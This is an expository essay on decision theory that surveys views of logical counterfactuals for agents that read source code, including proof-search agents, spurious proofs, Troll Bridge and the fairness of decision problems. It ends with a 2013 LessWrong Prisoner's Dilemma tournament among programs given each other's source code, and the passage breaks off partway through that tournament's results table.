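Taylor replied that the alternative is stranger still. Take an agent that its designers built to collect as much money as possible, and suppose that it goes right on its tenth turn. She saw three ways to make sense of this:

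- Going right really does collect the most money.
- The agent is pursuing some other goal.
- The agent isn't consistently pursuing any goal.

View one keeps the agent's code the same, so the first explanation has to apply. A calculation designed to find the best option now outputs "right", although left is obviously better. Taylor found this the hardest of the three to imagine, since we can easily picture an agent with an odd goal or a flaw. She added that the more exceptions an agent makes, the more reason we have to think an unusual process produced it.

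This is a good answer to the question of which supposition is easier to believe, but a less good answer to Demski, who was asking which supposition leads to good decisions. View one leaves the payoffs unchanged when it supposes that the agent goes right. Going right still pays 5, so the agent goes left, however odd the supposition was. Demski's complaint was that how well things go in another world, where a different program goes right, has little to do with what this agent should do now.

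Taylor noticed a similarity to the smoking lesion problem, where view one recommends smoking. But suppose that an agent with the lesion runs a program that smokes, and that only people without the lesion run a program that refrains. If we follow the change all the way back, this agent would not have had the lesion if it had refrained. Its risk of cancer would have been 1% instead of 99%, a reduction worth $980,000 to it, and it would have given up only $1,000 by not smoking. It therefore refrains, although refraining does not remove the lesion.

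Evidential decision theory is open to the same criticism, because it treats an act as evidence about what caused it. Taylor expected her view to have a lot in common with that theory, since both treat the kind of agent one is as a consequence of one's policy. She thought the lesion problem needed more careful analysis before anyone could draw conclusions from it.

By the end of the exchange, Demski found the proposal more plausible than at first but still expected it to fail because of the programs with exceptions. Taylor later came to think it works less well than she had believed. Her main worry was that it requires a collection of deterministic universes, one for each program the agent might have had, when the agent lives in only one. She moved back, without much confidence, towards counterfactual nonrealism, the other option she had considered, which holds that there is no fact about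 what would have happened if the agent had acted differently.

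## View four: rewrite nothing and deduce the consequences

Even if there is no fact about what would have happened otherwise, an agent still has to choose. It can do so without changing the world program. It assumes "I return C", works out what payoff follows from the program as written, and then does the same for "I return D". It doesn't yet know which assumption is false, and it can make either one true by returning that letter.

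This approach needs no special rule for quotations of the agent's text, since a quotation is just another part of the program to reason about. But one of the two assumptions contradicts the agent's source text, and anything follows from a contradiction, so the approach works only if the agent doesn't find that contradiction before it acts.

### Slepnev's agent

The agent in *What a reduction of “could” could look like* has the text of the world program and its own text. It works in two steps:

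1. It checks every string up to a fixed length to see whether the string is a valid proof that "the agent returns *a*" implies "the world program returns *u*", for some action *a* and payoff *u*.
2. It returns the action from the proved statement with the highest *u*.

```
def agent():
    pairs = proved_pairs(M)
    return max(pairs)[1]
```

Here `proved_pairs(M)` lists the payoff and the action from every such proof of up to M characters, and the last line returns the action paired with the highest payoff.

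Such a statement is vacuously true if the agent doesn't take the action it mentions, whatever the payoff.

In Newcomb's Problem, the agent finds easy proofs that taking one box implies a payoff of 1,000,000 and that taking both implies 1,000, so it takes one box. The statement about taking both boxes is then only vacuously true, because its premise is false. The agent has made the premise of the one-box statement true, so the payoff must be 1,000,000 as long as the agent's axioms prove only true statements.

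Similar reasoning shows why the agent doesn't run into the contradiction. Suppose it could prove that taking both boxes implies 1,000 and also that it implies 2,000. It could then prove that it doesn't take both boxes, and therefore that taking both implies a billion. It would then take both boxes, because a billion would be the highest payoff on its list, even though it had just proved that it wouldn't. This can't happen if the axioms are sound, so the agent never finds two different payoffs for one action, provided its limit leaves room for the extra steps.

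### Deducing where the agent matters

Slepnev's world program calls the agent by name, so a reader of the program can see where the action matters. Vladimir Nesov, who worked on these ideas with Slepnev, argued that the agent shouldn't rely on this. Nesov (2010), in *Controlling Constant Programs*, changes Newcomb's Problem so that the prediction comes from a program that provably computes the same result as the agent but is written differently:

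```
def newcomb():
    closed_box = 0 if predictor() == "both" else 1000000
    open_box = 1000 if agent() == "both" else 0
    return closed_box + open_box
```

If we look only for calls to `agent`, we find one, and taking both boxes at that call adds 1,000. An agent that searches for proofs can prove that `predictor()` and `agent()` return the same thing, and then deduce that taking one box yields 1,000,000 and taking both yields 1,000.

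In a third version, Nesov passes the agent's action to the world program as an input, so that the problem statement shows where the action goes. He thinks this makes the problem harder to solve correctly, because it draws attention to one dependence and away from the prediction, which matters just as much. He recommends filling in the input, forgetting where it was, and working out every dependence from the completed program. A commenter on Slepnev's post imagined a world program with two rewritten versions of the agent, one for the prediction and one for the choice. The agent's own text appears nowhere in that program, but the agent can still deduce how the payoff depends on what it returns.

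Nesov calls this *ambient control*, because the agent can affect the payoff through any part of the world program whose behaviour it can connect with its own. The world program takes no input, so its output is already determined, but Nesov argues that the agent can still control it. The agent usually can't work out in advance what it will return. Returning something settles that question, along with whatever the agent has proved to follow from that result.

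View one requires someone to draw a graph with arrows from the agent's function to everything that depends on it. In *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, Soares and Fallenstein count it as an advantage of proof search that no one has to draw this graph, since any proof about the payoff must establish the relevant connections. Their version goes through the possible payoffs from best to worst and returns the first action that provably leads to the payoff being considered. Against a copy of itself in the Prisoner's Dilemma, it finds no proof that either action leads to a payoff of 3. It moves on to 2, finds a proof that cooperating leads to that payoff, and cooperates.

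The connection has to be provable, though, and for some predictors the agent would find no proof that their result matches its own.

### What happens to quoted text

When a program reads the agent's source code, what the agent can deduce depends on how the program uses the text. If the program compares the text or computes a fingerprint of it, the agent can do the same calculation and prove the outcome. That outcome is the same under both assumptions about the agent's result, because neither assumption changes the text. If the program runs the text, the agent can prove that this run returns whatever `agent()` returns, so the program's move varies with the assumption.

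For World 2, the deduction has three steps:

1. Assume that `agent()` returns C.
2. The reader runs `source(agent)`, which is the same program, so the reader also returns C.
3. The payoff is therefore `payoff("C", "C")`, which is 2.

Starting from D instead gives 1, so the agent should cooperate. Slepnev's agent examines the reader's code to prove step 2 but never runs it, so the reader can run the agent without starting a regress.

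The same kind of deduction gives these results for the first four worlds:

| | Provable whatever the agent returns | If it returns 1 or C | If it returns 2 or D | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World 1 | The text is not `return 1` | 0 | 1 | Return 2 |
| World 2 | The reader copies the agent's result | 2 | 1 | Cooperate |
| World 3 | The fingerprint matches, so the reader copies the result | 2 | 1 | Cooperate |
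| World 4 | The fingerprint is on the list, so the reader cooperates | 2 | 3 | Defect |

An agent that follows this advice earns 1, 2, 2 and 3. Result-everywhere rewriting recommends the same actions, but it does so by deleting the link between the agent's text and its result, whereas here the link remains and the agent hasn't worked out the result yet.

### World 5 and the length of the proof

In World 5, the reader cooperates if it finds a proof of at most K characters that the agent's text returns C. Under view one, we had to decide whether this search depends on the agent's result or only on its text. With deduction, we can ask what each assumption implies about the search.

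Suppose first that the agent returns D. The reader then defects, provided its axioms prove only true statements, and the agent gets 1.

Now suppose that the agent returns C. Its run is a finite series of steps, each of which follows from the previous one by the rules of Python, so a record of the run is a proof that the agent returns C. If we know a limit on the number of steps the agent takes, we also know a limit on the length of this proof. When K is at least that large, "the agent returns C" implies that a short enough proof exists. The reader finds one and cooperates, and the payoff is 2, so the agent should cooperate.

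View one had trouble with a text that actually returns D, because there is no proof that it returns C, and so nothing to measure. An agent that is still deliberating needs only a limit on how long the record can be, which it can get without knowing which letter it will return.

When K is smaller, "I return C" no longer implies that the reader cooperates, because a proof much shorter than the full record may or may not exist. It then implies only that the payoff is either 2 or 0.

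Slepnev's agent looks for exact payoffs, so it would find none for cooperating. *Rational vs. real utilities in the cousin_it-Nesov model of UDT* describes a variant that looks for minimum payoffs instead. In World 5 with a small K, this variant can prove that cooperating brings at least 0 and defecting at least 1, so it defects and earns 1. A program simple enough for the reader to analyse could earn 2 by cooperating.

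The record of a proof search is very long. An alphabet of 100 characters gives 10²⁰ strings of ten characters, so even an agent that considers only proofs of that length could produce a record of more than 10²⁰ characters. The argument from the record applies only if the reader's budget is at least that large.

If the reader's budget is a little smaller than the agent's limit M, Slepnev's agent does badly for another reason. Suppose there were a proof of at most K characters that the agent returns C. The agent would find this proof too, and a few more lines would turn it into a proof that returning D implies a payoff of a thousand, since the premise is false. The agent would then return D, which contradicts the proof. So there is no such proof, the reader defects, and the agent can't get more than 1. A commenter on *Controlling Constant Programs* made the general point that if an agent proves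 that it takes some action, and has room to extend the proof a little, it doesn't take that action. In World 5, a more thorough search can therefore lower the agent's payoff by a point.

Soares and Fallenstein warn that the proofs an agent needs may not exist if others try to predict the agent by searching for proofs about it. For example, even when K is large, an agent with the same axioms as the reader can't prove in general that those axioms are free of error, so it may be unable to rule out that the reader cooperates with a defector. The agent could then prove only that defecting brings at least 1. This doesn't harm Slepnev's agent, because it finds a proof that cooperating brings 2 and no proof that defecting brings more.

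### Proofs that make themselves true

The most serious difficulty is that an agent can find a valid proof that leads it to make a bad choice. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of an agent that can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill and keeps the one it takes. The agent spends a long time searching for a proof that taking the $5 leads to some payoff *x*, taking the $10 leads to some payoff *y*, and *x* is greater than *y*. If it finds one, it takes the $5. Otherwise, it takes the $10.

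If the search is long enough, the agent takes the 5, even though this procedure looks safe. Let P be the statement "taking the 5 implies a payoff of 5, and taking the 10 implies a payoff of 0". If P has a proof, the agent finds it and takes the 5. The first half of P is then true because the agent gets $5, and the second half is vacuously true because the agent doesn't take the 10. So if P has a proof, P is true. By Löb's theorem, which also makes two DUPOCs cooperate, P has a proof, so the agent takes the 5.

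Demski and Garrabrant call this a *spurious proof*. In the earlier example of the program that always returns Low, someone else misjudged an action because the program provably never took it. Here the agent misjudges its own action, and thinking longer doesn't help, because its choice makes the statement true.

Slepnev's guarantee covers only the statement that the agent acts on. One commenter on his post imagined an agent that proves that returning 1 implies 5 and returning 2 implies 1,000. It returns 2 and does get 1,000, but nothing shows that it would have got 5 by returning 1. The commenter also considered an agent that relies on a source of probabilities instead of proofs. The world pays 1,000 for returning 1 and 5 for returning 2, and the source assigns 99% to each of these statements:

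- Returning 1 implies a payoff of 1.
- Returning 2 implies a payoff of 5.

The agent returns 2 and gets 5, so both statements turn out true. A source of information can therefore mislead the agent badly even if it never assigns high confidence to a false statement.

*An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* credits Benja Fallenstein with first noticing the problem. UDT is updateless decision theory, which these authors were trying to make precise. In the post's own example, an agent accepts a proof from outside, checks that it is valid, and acts on it. Someone who wants the agent to choose badly can supply a spurious proof that passes the check.

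With the two bills, Slepnev's original agent is safe if its limit is high enough. It collects all the proofs it can find, including the ordinary one that taking the 10 implies 10. If it took the 5, it would need a proof that the 5 brings at least 10, and that claim would be false. But someone has to choose the limit, which Slepnev (2011) calls a "magic constant" in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* because the world program doesn't determine it. If the world is complicated, the ordinary proof may not fit within the limit. Demski and Garrabrant point out that a spurious proof may still fit, since it can skip the complicated calculation.

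Search order matters for agents that stop at the first proof they find. *UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) studies agents that test possible payoffs for each action in a fixed order and keep the first payoff they can prove. The derivation of a spurious proof relies on the agent knowing this order, because the agent has to know which proof it would find first.

Suppose such an agent tests 5 first for the $5 bill and 0 first for the $10 bill. If there were a proof that it doesn't take the 10, it would find "taking the 10 implies 0" and take the 5. By Löb's theorem, there is such a proof, and the agent takes the 5. If the agent instead tests the highest possible payoff first, a proof that it doesn't take the 10 would lead it to find "taking the 10 implies the highest possible payoff". It would then take the 10, so there can't be such a proof. Benson-Tilsen shows that, for this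 class of agents, only this order guarantees the best action whatever the payoffs are. Soares and Fallenstein's version also starts from the best payoff, which protects it in the same way.

### Acting against the proof

Nesov suggested a direct way to block spurious proofs, which is to take any action that you can prove you won't take. *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* puts this rule at the start of the agent's procedure:

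1. If there is a proof that you don't take some action, take that action.
2. Otherwise, for each action, find a payoff that the action provably leads to. If some action has none, give up.
3. Take the action with the highest payoff.

This version removes the arbitrary limit on proof length by giving the agent an oracle, an imaginary device that determines whether a given statement has a proof.

If the axioms are sound, the first step never applies, because a proof that the agent doesn't take the $10 bill would cause it to take that bill, making the proof's conclusion false. There also can't be a proof that taking the $10 bill implies a payoff of 0. Combined with the ordinary proof that taking it implies a payoff of 10, it would prove that the agent doesn't take the bill. So each action has just one provable payoff, and the agent picks the better bill.

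People call this "playing chicken with the universe", after the game in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. Benson-Tilsen finds the rule unappealing because the agent deliberately sabotages its self-knowledge. He also says it is unclear whether such an agent would keep the rule if it could edit its own code. The rule is also hard to adapt to probabilities. An agent could take any action that has probability zero, but this may give the action only an infinitesimal probability, smaller than any ordinary positive number.

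The rule also has a drawback in World 5. Keeping the agent's action unprovable protects it from spurious proofs but prevents it from showing the reader that it cooperates. Suppose the reader and the agent use the same axioms. A proof that the agent returns C would show that it doesn't return D, and the rule would then make it return D. So no such proof exists, however large the reader's budget is. The record of the run is no longer a proof either, because the agent relies on an oracle whose answers can't all be derived from the axioms. The reader therefore defects, and the agent gets at most 1.

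An agent could try each action occasionally at random and learn from experience, instead of reasoning about actions it never takes. Demski and Garrabrant object with the example of someone applying for a job as a security guard. The interviewer is an excellent judge of character, or can read the applicant's source code. A theft that happens only as a rare random experiment might go unpunished, because the interviewer can't predict it or regards it as an anomaly, whereas a program that routinely steals would look unreliable to anyone who read it. The agent therefore learns what happens when it steals unpredictably, not what would happen if its code made it steal routinely.

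### Troll Bridge

*Troll Bridge* describes a problem where the blocking rule causes a new mistake, and credits the results to Sam Eisenstat. An agent gets 10 for crossing a bridge safely and 0 for staying off. If the agent crosses "for a dumb reason", a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10. In the first version, the agent takes the action with the highest provable payoff, and the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses and its axioms are inconsistent.

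The agent can prove that crossing leads to −10:

1. Suppose that "crossing implies −10" has a proof, and that the agent crosses anyway.
2. It would cross only if it had also proved a higher payoff for crossing. The axioms then imply two different payoffs for an action that the agent really takes, so they are inconsistent.
3. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and the payoff is −10.
4. So if "crossing implies −10" has a proof, it is true. By Löb's theorem, it has a proof.

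The agent stays off the bridge and gets 0. The post objects to the agent's reasoning. The agent should be unsure what would happen if it crossed, but it is certain that the bridge would blow up, as if crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent. The post doesn't object to the decision itself, because an agent can't prove that its own axioms are consistent and so can't prove that crossing is safe.

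A commenter thought the reasoning was sound because an agent that crosses must have proved that crossing is a good idea, and so that its axioms are consistent. Only inconsistent axioms can prove their own consistency. The reply compares the agent's decision to choosing a move in chess. To find out whether a move is bad, you have to work out its consequences without assuming that you would have to be insane to make it. Otherwise, you may avoid the move only because it looks insane, and it may look insane only because you always avoid it.

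In the probabilistic version, the agent also makes the wrong decision. It crosses if it is certain that it won't cross, which is the blocking rule stated in probabilities, and otherwise takes the action with the higher expected payoff. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the rule. By a similar argument, the agent becomes certain that crossing leads to the explosion. It refuses to cross even if it would lose only a millionth of a point in the explosion and gain 10 by crossing safely. An agent that weighed this risk would cross unless it was almost certain that its own logic was faulty.

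Experience doesn't reliably help either. The post describes a learning agent that crosses safely many times, collecting 10 each time, until it finds the proof and stops crossing.

The post compares the problem to the smoking lesion. A proof-based agent and an agent that follows evidential decision theory both evaluate an action by adding "I do this" to their beliefs, as if they had just observed it. The assumption can then count as evidence that something was already wrong with the agent.

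Dropping the blocking rule would let the ordinary spurious proofs back in, and they are much more common than trolls. A commenter on Slepnev's 2011 post suggested another way to tell genuine consequences from spurious ones, which is to reject a conditional if its shortest proof works by proving its premise false. Slepnev replied that someone could change the formal system to make some proofs longer than others, and the criterion would then give bad results. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* presents a further difficulty for such proposals, using a problem related to Troll Bridge. An agent gets 5 for one action, and for the other it gets 10 if arithmetic is consistent and 0 if it isn't. *Troll Bridge* leaves open whether a better account of counterfactuals could solve the problem, or whether agents that reason logically will always be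 vulnerable to it.

### After the agent has acted

All this reasoning depends on the agent not yet knowing what it will do. Counterfactual nonrealism, the position Taylor moved back towards, accepts this. While the agent is uncertain, it can use conditionals like "if I cooperate, I get 2" to choose.

Taylor objects that these conditionals stop being informative once the agent can deduce its own action. Suppose an agent in World 2 cooperates and earns 2, then later deduces from its source code that it was always going to return C. The assumption "I returned D" now contradicts what the agent knows, so it implies a payoff of 1 but also payoffs of 3 and a million. The agent can no longer use such conditionals to explain why cooperating was the better choice. An observer with more computing power might have had the same problem even before the agent acted. Taylor thinks this makes it hard for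 one agent to judge another's decision, because they know different things and so disagree about which conditionals are informative.

Slepnev acknowledged a similar limit from the start. His method explains how an agent can consider its own possible actions, but he wrote that it "will fail miserably" if one agent uses it to reason about another. For example, view one gave the impossible answer that the program `return 1` in World 1 would have earned 11 by returning 2. Deduction also yields 11, but it yields every other number as well, so an observer can't tell whether the program made a mistake.

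Nesov probably wouldn't see this as a defect. On his account, the agent only needs to care about the payoff in the actual world, and the worlds it seems to compare are by-products of its proofs. This is enough for an agent that has to choose an action, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know whether the agent chose well.

The observer could try to ignore what she knows about the agent's result and use only proofs that don't look inside the agent. A commenter on Slepnev's 2011 post similarly suggested that conditionals with such proofs are genuine. This works in Worlds 1 to 4, where she can check the text and its fingerprint without working out what the text returns. But Slepnev answered that the world program isn't neatly divided into the agent and everything else, so she would first have to find every place where the agent occurs. Proof search was supposed to make that unnecessary.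 In World 5 she may also have to look inside the agent, because whether a short proof exists can depend on how its code works.

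## View five: set such problems aside as unfair

The first four views disagree mostly about worlds where two programs can act alike and still earn different amounts. On the fifth view, such worlds are a poor test of decision-making, because a decision theory can only tell an agent what to do. A player who loses a point because of a stray comment in her program hasn't made a bad decision. We should therefore judge a decision theory on problems where the payoff depends on what the agent does or would do, and ignore problems where it depends on how someone wrote the agent's code.

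### Two definitions of fairness

In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky imagines a predictor that puts a million dollars into box A only if it expects the agent to choose by alphabetical order. Agents that choose this way get the million, and agents that take box A for any other reason don't. The predictor rewards a method of choosing rather than the choice itself, so Yudkowsky doesn't conclude that the alphabet is a good guide to action.

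He calls a problem fair if doing worse than other agents on it reflects badly on an agent's rationality. He makes this more exact by requiring problems to be *decision-determined*, meaning that all agents who make the same decision receive the same payoff, whatever algorithm they use. Ordinary payoff tables have this condition built in because their rows list actions rather than algorithms.

Past results can't establish that a problem meets this condition. Suppose everyone who took vaccine A was sick for a week and everyone who took vaccine B was sick for a month. The problem looks decision-determined. But perhaps B causes a month of sickness in people with a certain gene and a day of sickness in everyone else, and only people with the gene have chosen it so far. Yudkowsky therefore applies his condition to the rule that produces the payoffs. No step of the rule may refer to anything about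 the agent except what it decides.

Newcomb's Problem passes this test in its usual form. The rule uses the agent's decision twice, once when the predictor fills the closed box and once when the agent chooses. Robert Nozick's original 1969 version fails it because the predictor leaves the box empty for anyone it expects to decide by tossing a coin.

Yudkowsky and Soares call a problem fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on its behaviour "in the dilemma at hand". This excludes a mind reader who gives a million dollars to anyone who would take both boxes in Newcomb's Problem, since the payout depends on behaviour in a different dilemma. They describe the definition as informal and say that someone still has to find a satisfactory formal one.

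The two definitions may differ about decisions that an agent never gets to make. Yudkowsky allows the rule to refer only to decisions that the agent definitely faces. Read strictly, this excludes Counterfactual Mugging, where the agent decides about the $100 only if the coin lands heads. Yudkowsky and Soares seem to intend something broader. In discussing fairness, they count it in their theory's favor that an agent following it refuses to pay a blackmailer who acts only if she predicts that the victim would pay. An agent that would refuse never receives the letter, so its payoff depends on a decision it doesn't face.

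### Sorting the test worlds

We can check a world for fairness by seeing whether all programs that return the same thing earn the same amount. "First action" again means returning 1 in World 1 and C elsewhere.

| | Programs that take the first action earn | Programs that take the second action earn | Fair? |
|---|---|---|---|
| World 1 | 10 or 0 | 1 | No |
| World 2 | 2 | 1 | Yes |
| World 3 | 2 or 0 | 1 | No |
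| World 4 | 2 or 0 | 3 or 1 | No |
| World 5 | 2 or 0 | 1 | Only among programs that are equally easy to analyse |

World 2 is fair even though its reader receives the agent's text, because the reader only runs the text. Simulation-based programs such as the ε-grounded FairBot are fair opponents for the same reason. CliqueBot is not a fair opponent, because it defects against any cooperator whose text differs from its own.

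In World 3, the unfairness affects only programs that cooperate, because a program that defects gets 1 whether or not the reader recognises it. The vaccine example applies to World 4. If everyone who has played so far happened to be on the list, every cooperator on record would have received 2 and every defector 3, and the world would look fair until an unlisted program arrived.

### Giving the world only a strategy

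One could try to guarantee fairness by restricting how problems are written. LessWrong's *Agent Simulates Predictor* collects posts about versions of Newcomb's Problem in which the agent can predict its predictor, including one that asks whether the problem is fair. In a discussion of this problem, one participant proposed giving the world program only the agent's *strategy*, a function that returns a decision for each possible input. The world program may call this function any number of times but may not refer to the agent's choices in any other way. A decision theory is a separate program that reads the world program and produces a strategy.

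World 2 fits this format, because running the agent's text gives the same result as calling its strategy:

```
def world_2(strategy):
    return payoff(strategy(), strategy())
```

The other four worlds don't fit, since a strategy comes with no text to compare, fingerprint or analyse.

Another participant asked how anyone could enforce the rule that the world must not depend on the agent. Someone could copy the agent's code, rename all the symbols, obfuscate the result, and run it on an emulated computer somewhere inside the world program.

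The first participant answered that nobody can do this, because the world program is written before the strategy exists. If an author wants a copy of the agent, the world program has to include the rules for making it. Otherwise the "copy" is an unrelated agent. The objector replied that copying an agent doesn't require knowing its strategy. The agent's code reads the world and works out a strategy, and that code can exist before anyone writes the world. The same code may work out a different strategy in the new world.

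The objector seems right about this. Suppose an agent plays the Prisoner's Dilemma against a hidden copy of its own code. The world program calls `strategy()` only once, so someone who trusts the format will treat the opponent's move as fixed and recommend defecting, which is the same mistake that call-only rewriting makes in World 2.

The objector also thought the dispute missed the main point, which was that a world can depend on an agent in ways too convoluted for anyone to discover, and that "we don't get to choose the real world".

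### Problems that simulate a theory

A problem can put one theory at a disadvantage even if nothing in it reads the player's source code. The LessWrong user drnickbone showed this in *Problematic Problems for TDT* (timeless decision theory). The post begins with a plainly unfair problem, in which a predictor leaves the closed box empty if it detects that the player uses TDT. It then describes two problems that look fair.

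The first has the same structure as the variant of Newcomb's Problem discussed under view two, but the predictor simulates a timeless agent and fills the closed box if that agent takes one box:

```
def problem_1():
    closed_box = 1000000 if timeless_agent() == "one" else 0
    open_box = 1000 if agent() == "both" else 0
    return closed_box + open_box
```

As in that variant, an agent of the simulated kind takes one box and misses the extra $1,000 that any other agent can get by taking both. If the open box contained almost $1 million instead, the others would get nearly twice as much as the timeless agent.

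In the second problem there are ten boxes, and the player may take only one. The predictor works out which box a timeless agent is least likely to take and puts a million dollars there. If there is a tie, it uses the tied box with the lowest number. A timeless agent does best by choosing each box with equal probability, which gives it a 10% chance of winning. All ten boxes then tie, so the money is in box 1, and any other agent can take it. Adding more boxes can make the timeless agent's chance as small as we like.

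Both problems pass the test for the five worlds. In the first, every agent that takes one box gets $1,000,000, and every agent that takes both gets $1,001,000, whatever its code. Commenters still disagreed about whether the problem is fair. One argued that the agents don't really face the same problem, because every other agent knows that it isn't the simulated one. The timeless agent lacks this information because of what it is, not because of anything it decides.

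A trivial change to the agent's text can supply the missing information. One commenter imagined two timeless agents, Alice and Bob, whose programs differ only in a comment that gives the agent's name. The predictor reveals that it simulated Alice. Alice can't tell whether it is the simulation, so it takes one box. Bob sees the different comment in its own code and concludes that it isn't the simulation. It takes both boxes and gets $1,000 more than Alice, even though the world program never reads the player's text.

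The author worried that agents like these would treat each other as strangers in a Prisoner's Dilemma and defect, as two slightly different CliqueBots do. The commenter thought they could avoid this, because each agent in the Prisoner's Dilemma sees an opponent identical to itself except for the comment. Their situations are therefore the same, and they can expect to make the same choice. Their situations differ in the problem with the boxes, because the simulated Alice learned that the predictor had simulated her own code, while the real Bob learned that it had simulated somebody else's.

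This helps Bob but not Alice. For every variant of the theory, some problem simulates exactly that variant, so no variant does best on all such problems.

Another version, from a follow-up discussion, gives two agents the same chance of being simulated. The predictor tosses a coin and simulates a causal agent on heads and a timeless agent on tails. As before, it fills the closed box if the simulated agent takes one box. The causal agent always takes both boxes, so the closed box is empty on heads. If the timeless agent takes one box, it gets $1,000,000 on tails and nothing on heads, an average of $500,000. The causal agent averages $501,000 because it also takes the $1,000 each time. The timeless agent can't do better by copying the causal agent, since the closed box would then always be empty and both would get $1,000.

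A commenter replied that the causal agent is still making a mistake, because if it took one box too, the closed box would always be full and it would get $1,000,000. Its mistake costs the timeless agent slightly more than it costs the causal agent. On this reading, the better decision-maker can earn less even when the predictor treats both agents equally.

### A proof that no theory wins every fair problem

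Benja Fallenstein turned drnickbone's argument into a theorem. The setting is provability logic, a formal language for statements about what a set of axioms can prove. A decision problem `P` takes an agent and determines an outcome. Fallenstein calls the problem *extensional* if, for any two agents `a` and `b`,

```
(a ↔ b) → (P(a) ↔ P(b))
```

In words, if two agents take the same action, they get the same outcome. The problem is *provably* extensional if the logic can prove this statement.

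The condition holds automatically if the problem uses only the agents' actions, as World 2 does. It can fail if the problem depends on what someone can prove about an agent, even without any limit on the length of the proof. Suppose that one agent always cooperates, and another cooperates if the axioms of arithmetic are consistent. Assuming that they are, both agents cooperate. But only the first has a proof that it does, because consistent axioms of this kind can't prove their own consistency. A reader like the one in World 5 would cooperate with the first agent and defect against the second. (Like FairBot without a budget, the second agent isn't quite a program. Among ordinary programs that finish, World 5 is unfair only because the reader has a budget.)

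For every decision theory in this setting, Fallenstein constructs a provably extensional problem on which the theory does badly. With payoffs of 1 and 2, it looks like this:

```
def evil_world():
    if agent() == victim():
        return 1
    return 2
```

Here `victim` is an agent that follows the theory in question and faces this same world. Suppose the victim returns C. Then every agent that returns C gets 1 and every agent that returns D gets 2, so the problem is extensional. An agent that follows the theory does what the victim does and gets 1, while the constant program `return "D"` gets 2. If the victim returns D instead, `return "C"` gets 2.

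In a footnote, Yudkowsky and Soares mention a similar game that punishes anyone who acts like a copy of Fiona, their name for an agent that follows functional decision theory. They find the game intuitively unfair to Fiona and suggest comparing how she does in it with how a causal agent does in a game that punishes acting like a causal agent. But they don't know how to find the matching game for an arbitrary problem, or whether one always exists.

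Fallenstein also proved that, for every provably extensional problem, adding some finite list of true axioms lets a version of updateless decision theory get the best outcome available to any agent. Like Soares and Fallenstein's agent under view four, this version starts by looking for proofs about the best outcome. Because the problem is extensional, each action leads to one fixed outcome, which the extra axioms specify. In the example, the axioms are that C leads to 1 and D leads to 2. An agent with these axioms returns D and gets 2. This is a different agent from the one the problem was built to defeat, and another problem defeats it.

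This result assumes that someone supplies the agent with the answer. *Improving the modal UDT optimality result* proves a version with a weaker assumption. On any provably extensional problem, the agent does at least as well as a given rival if its axioms can prove which action the rival takes and what outcome the rival gets. In an extensional problem, the agent would get the same outcome as the rival by taking the same action, so it can prove that this outcome is available to it. A commenter on Fallenstein's work thought that this explained why rivals win the evil problems. A rival has to think for longer than the victim to predict it, so it wins by knowing more, not by using a better method.

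### Advice for an agent in an unfair world

When a problem is fair, agents can learn from the success of others. If the agents that cooperate in World 2 earn more than those that defect, an agent there has good reason to cooperate too. In World 1, an agent that sees `return 1` earn 10 and copies its action earns nothing. Comparing the winnings of different agents is therefore a much better test of a decision theory in World 2 than in World 1. Without a fairness restriction, anyone could refute any decision theory by inventing a predictor that penalizes agents for using it.

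But an agent facing an unfair problem still has to act. A commenter on *Problematic Problems for TDT* imagined a Newcomb's Problem that also pays causal agents a billion dollars just for turning up. A timeless agent can't get the billion, but it should still leave with $1,000,000 rather than $1,000. The commenter distinguished winning as much as one can from winning more than every other agent, and only the second is unreasonable to demand when the problem is unfair.

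Calling World 3 or World 4 unfair doesn't help an agent there choose between C and D. It also leaves open what to hold fixed when we imagine the agent acting otherwise. The fairness test compares different programs that return the same thing, but the agent has one program and needs to compare the different things it might return. These two comparisons can give different answers even in a fair problem. In the evil world, an agent that uses result-everywhere rewriting concludes that it will get 1 whatever it does, because the victim's action changes along with its own, but the table of programs shows 2 for one of the actions.

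People also disagree about which problems are fair. Yudkowsky suggests that causal decision theory suits a narrower class of problems, in which the payoff depends only on actions the agent has already taken. Newcomb's Problem is unfair by that standard, and some causal decision theorists complain that it rewards irrationality. Yudkowsky replies with an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A traveller stranded in the desert promises to pay a driver $100 for a lift that costs the driver $20. The driver is a good judge of character and helps only people she expects to keep their promise. She doesn't care how the traveller makes decisions and only wants to be paid, so she isn't being hostile or arbitrary when she relies on a prediction.

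A similar argument applies to readers of source code. Suppose the driver has only a minute to read the traveller's program. She may sensibly leave behind any traveller whose program she can't follow, including some who would have paid. This is World 5 in another form, and it is unfair by both definitions, because the driver treats two travellers differently even though both would pay. But she is no more hostile than before, and programmers have already held tournaments in which programs receive each other's code.

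Someone who holds the fifth view could say that the traveller has a design problem, and that her programmer should have written simpler code. That is good advice for the programmer, but it doesn't help a program that is already in the desert.

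## What happened when programs read each other's source

Hobbyists and researchers have run experiments in which programs read each other's source code. These experiments show what kinds of code-reading programs people and AI systems write, and how fragile exact comparison of source code is. None of them tests which counterfactual an agent should use, because they score programs by what they earn, and those scores don't depend on what we suppose would have happened otherwise.

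### A tournament with visible source code

In 2013, LessWrong users held a Prisoner's Dilemma tournament for programs written in Scheme, a dialect of Lisp. Each program played every other entry once. It received its opponent's source code and had ten seconds to return C (cooperate) or D (defect). A program that crashed or ran out of time was scored as if it had cooperated, but its opponent was scored as if it had faced a defector.

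Of the 21 entries, Margaret Sy's won with 39 points, followed by those of rpglover64 (38 points) and THE BLACK KNIGHT (36 points). All three programs ignored the opponent's code and chose at random. Sy's defected 80% of the time, and the other two defected 50% of the time.

Luck played a large part because each pair met only once. Three entries that always cooperated scored 24, 26 and 28, although they behaved identically. One participant later reran the whole tournament 100 times and averaged the scores:

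| Entry | What it did | Official score | Average of 100 reruns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margaret Sy | Chose at random, mostly defecting | 39 | 34.95 |
| rpglover64 | Chose at random | 38 | 32.03 |
| THE BLACK KNIGHT | Chose at random | 36 | 32.48 |
| selbram | Ran the opponent, and defected in every official match | 34 | 36.15 |
| Quinn | Cooperated only with the three that always cooperate | 33 | 37.08 |

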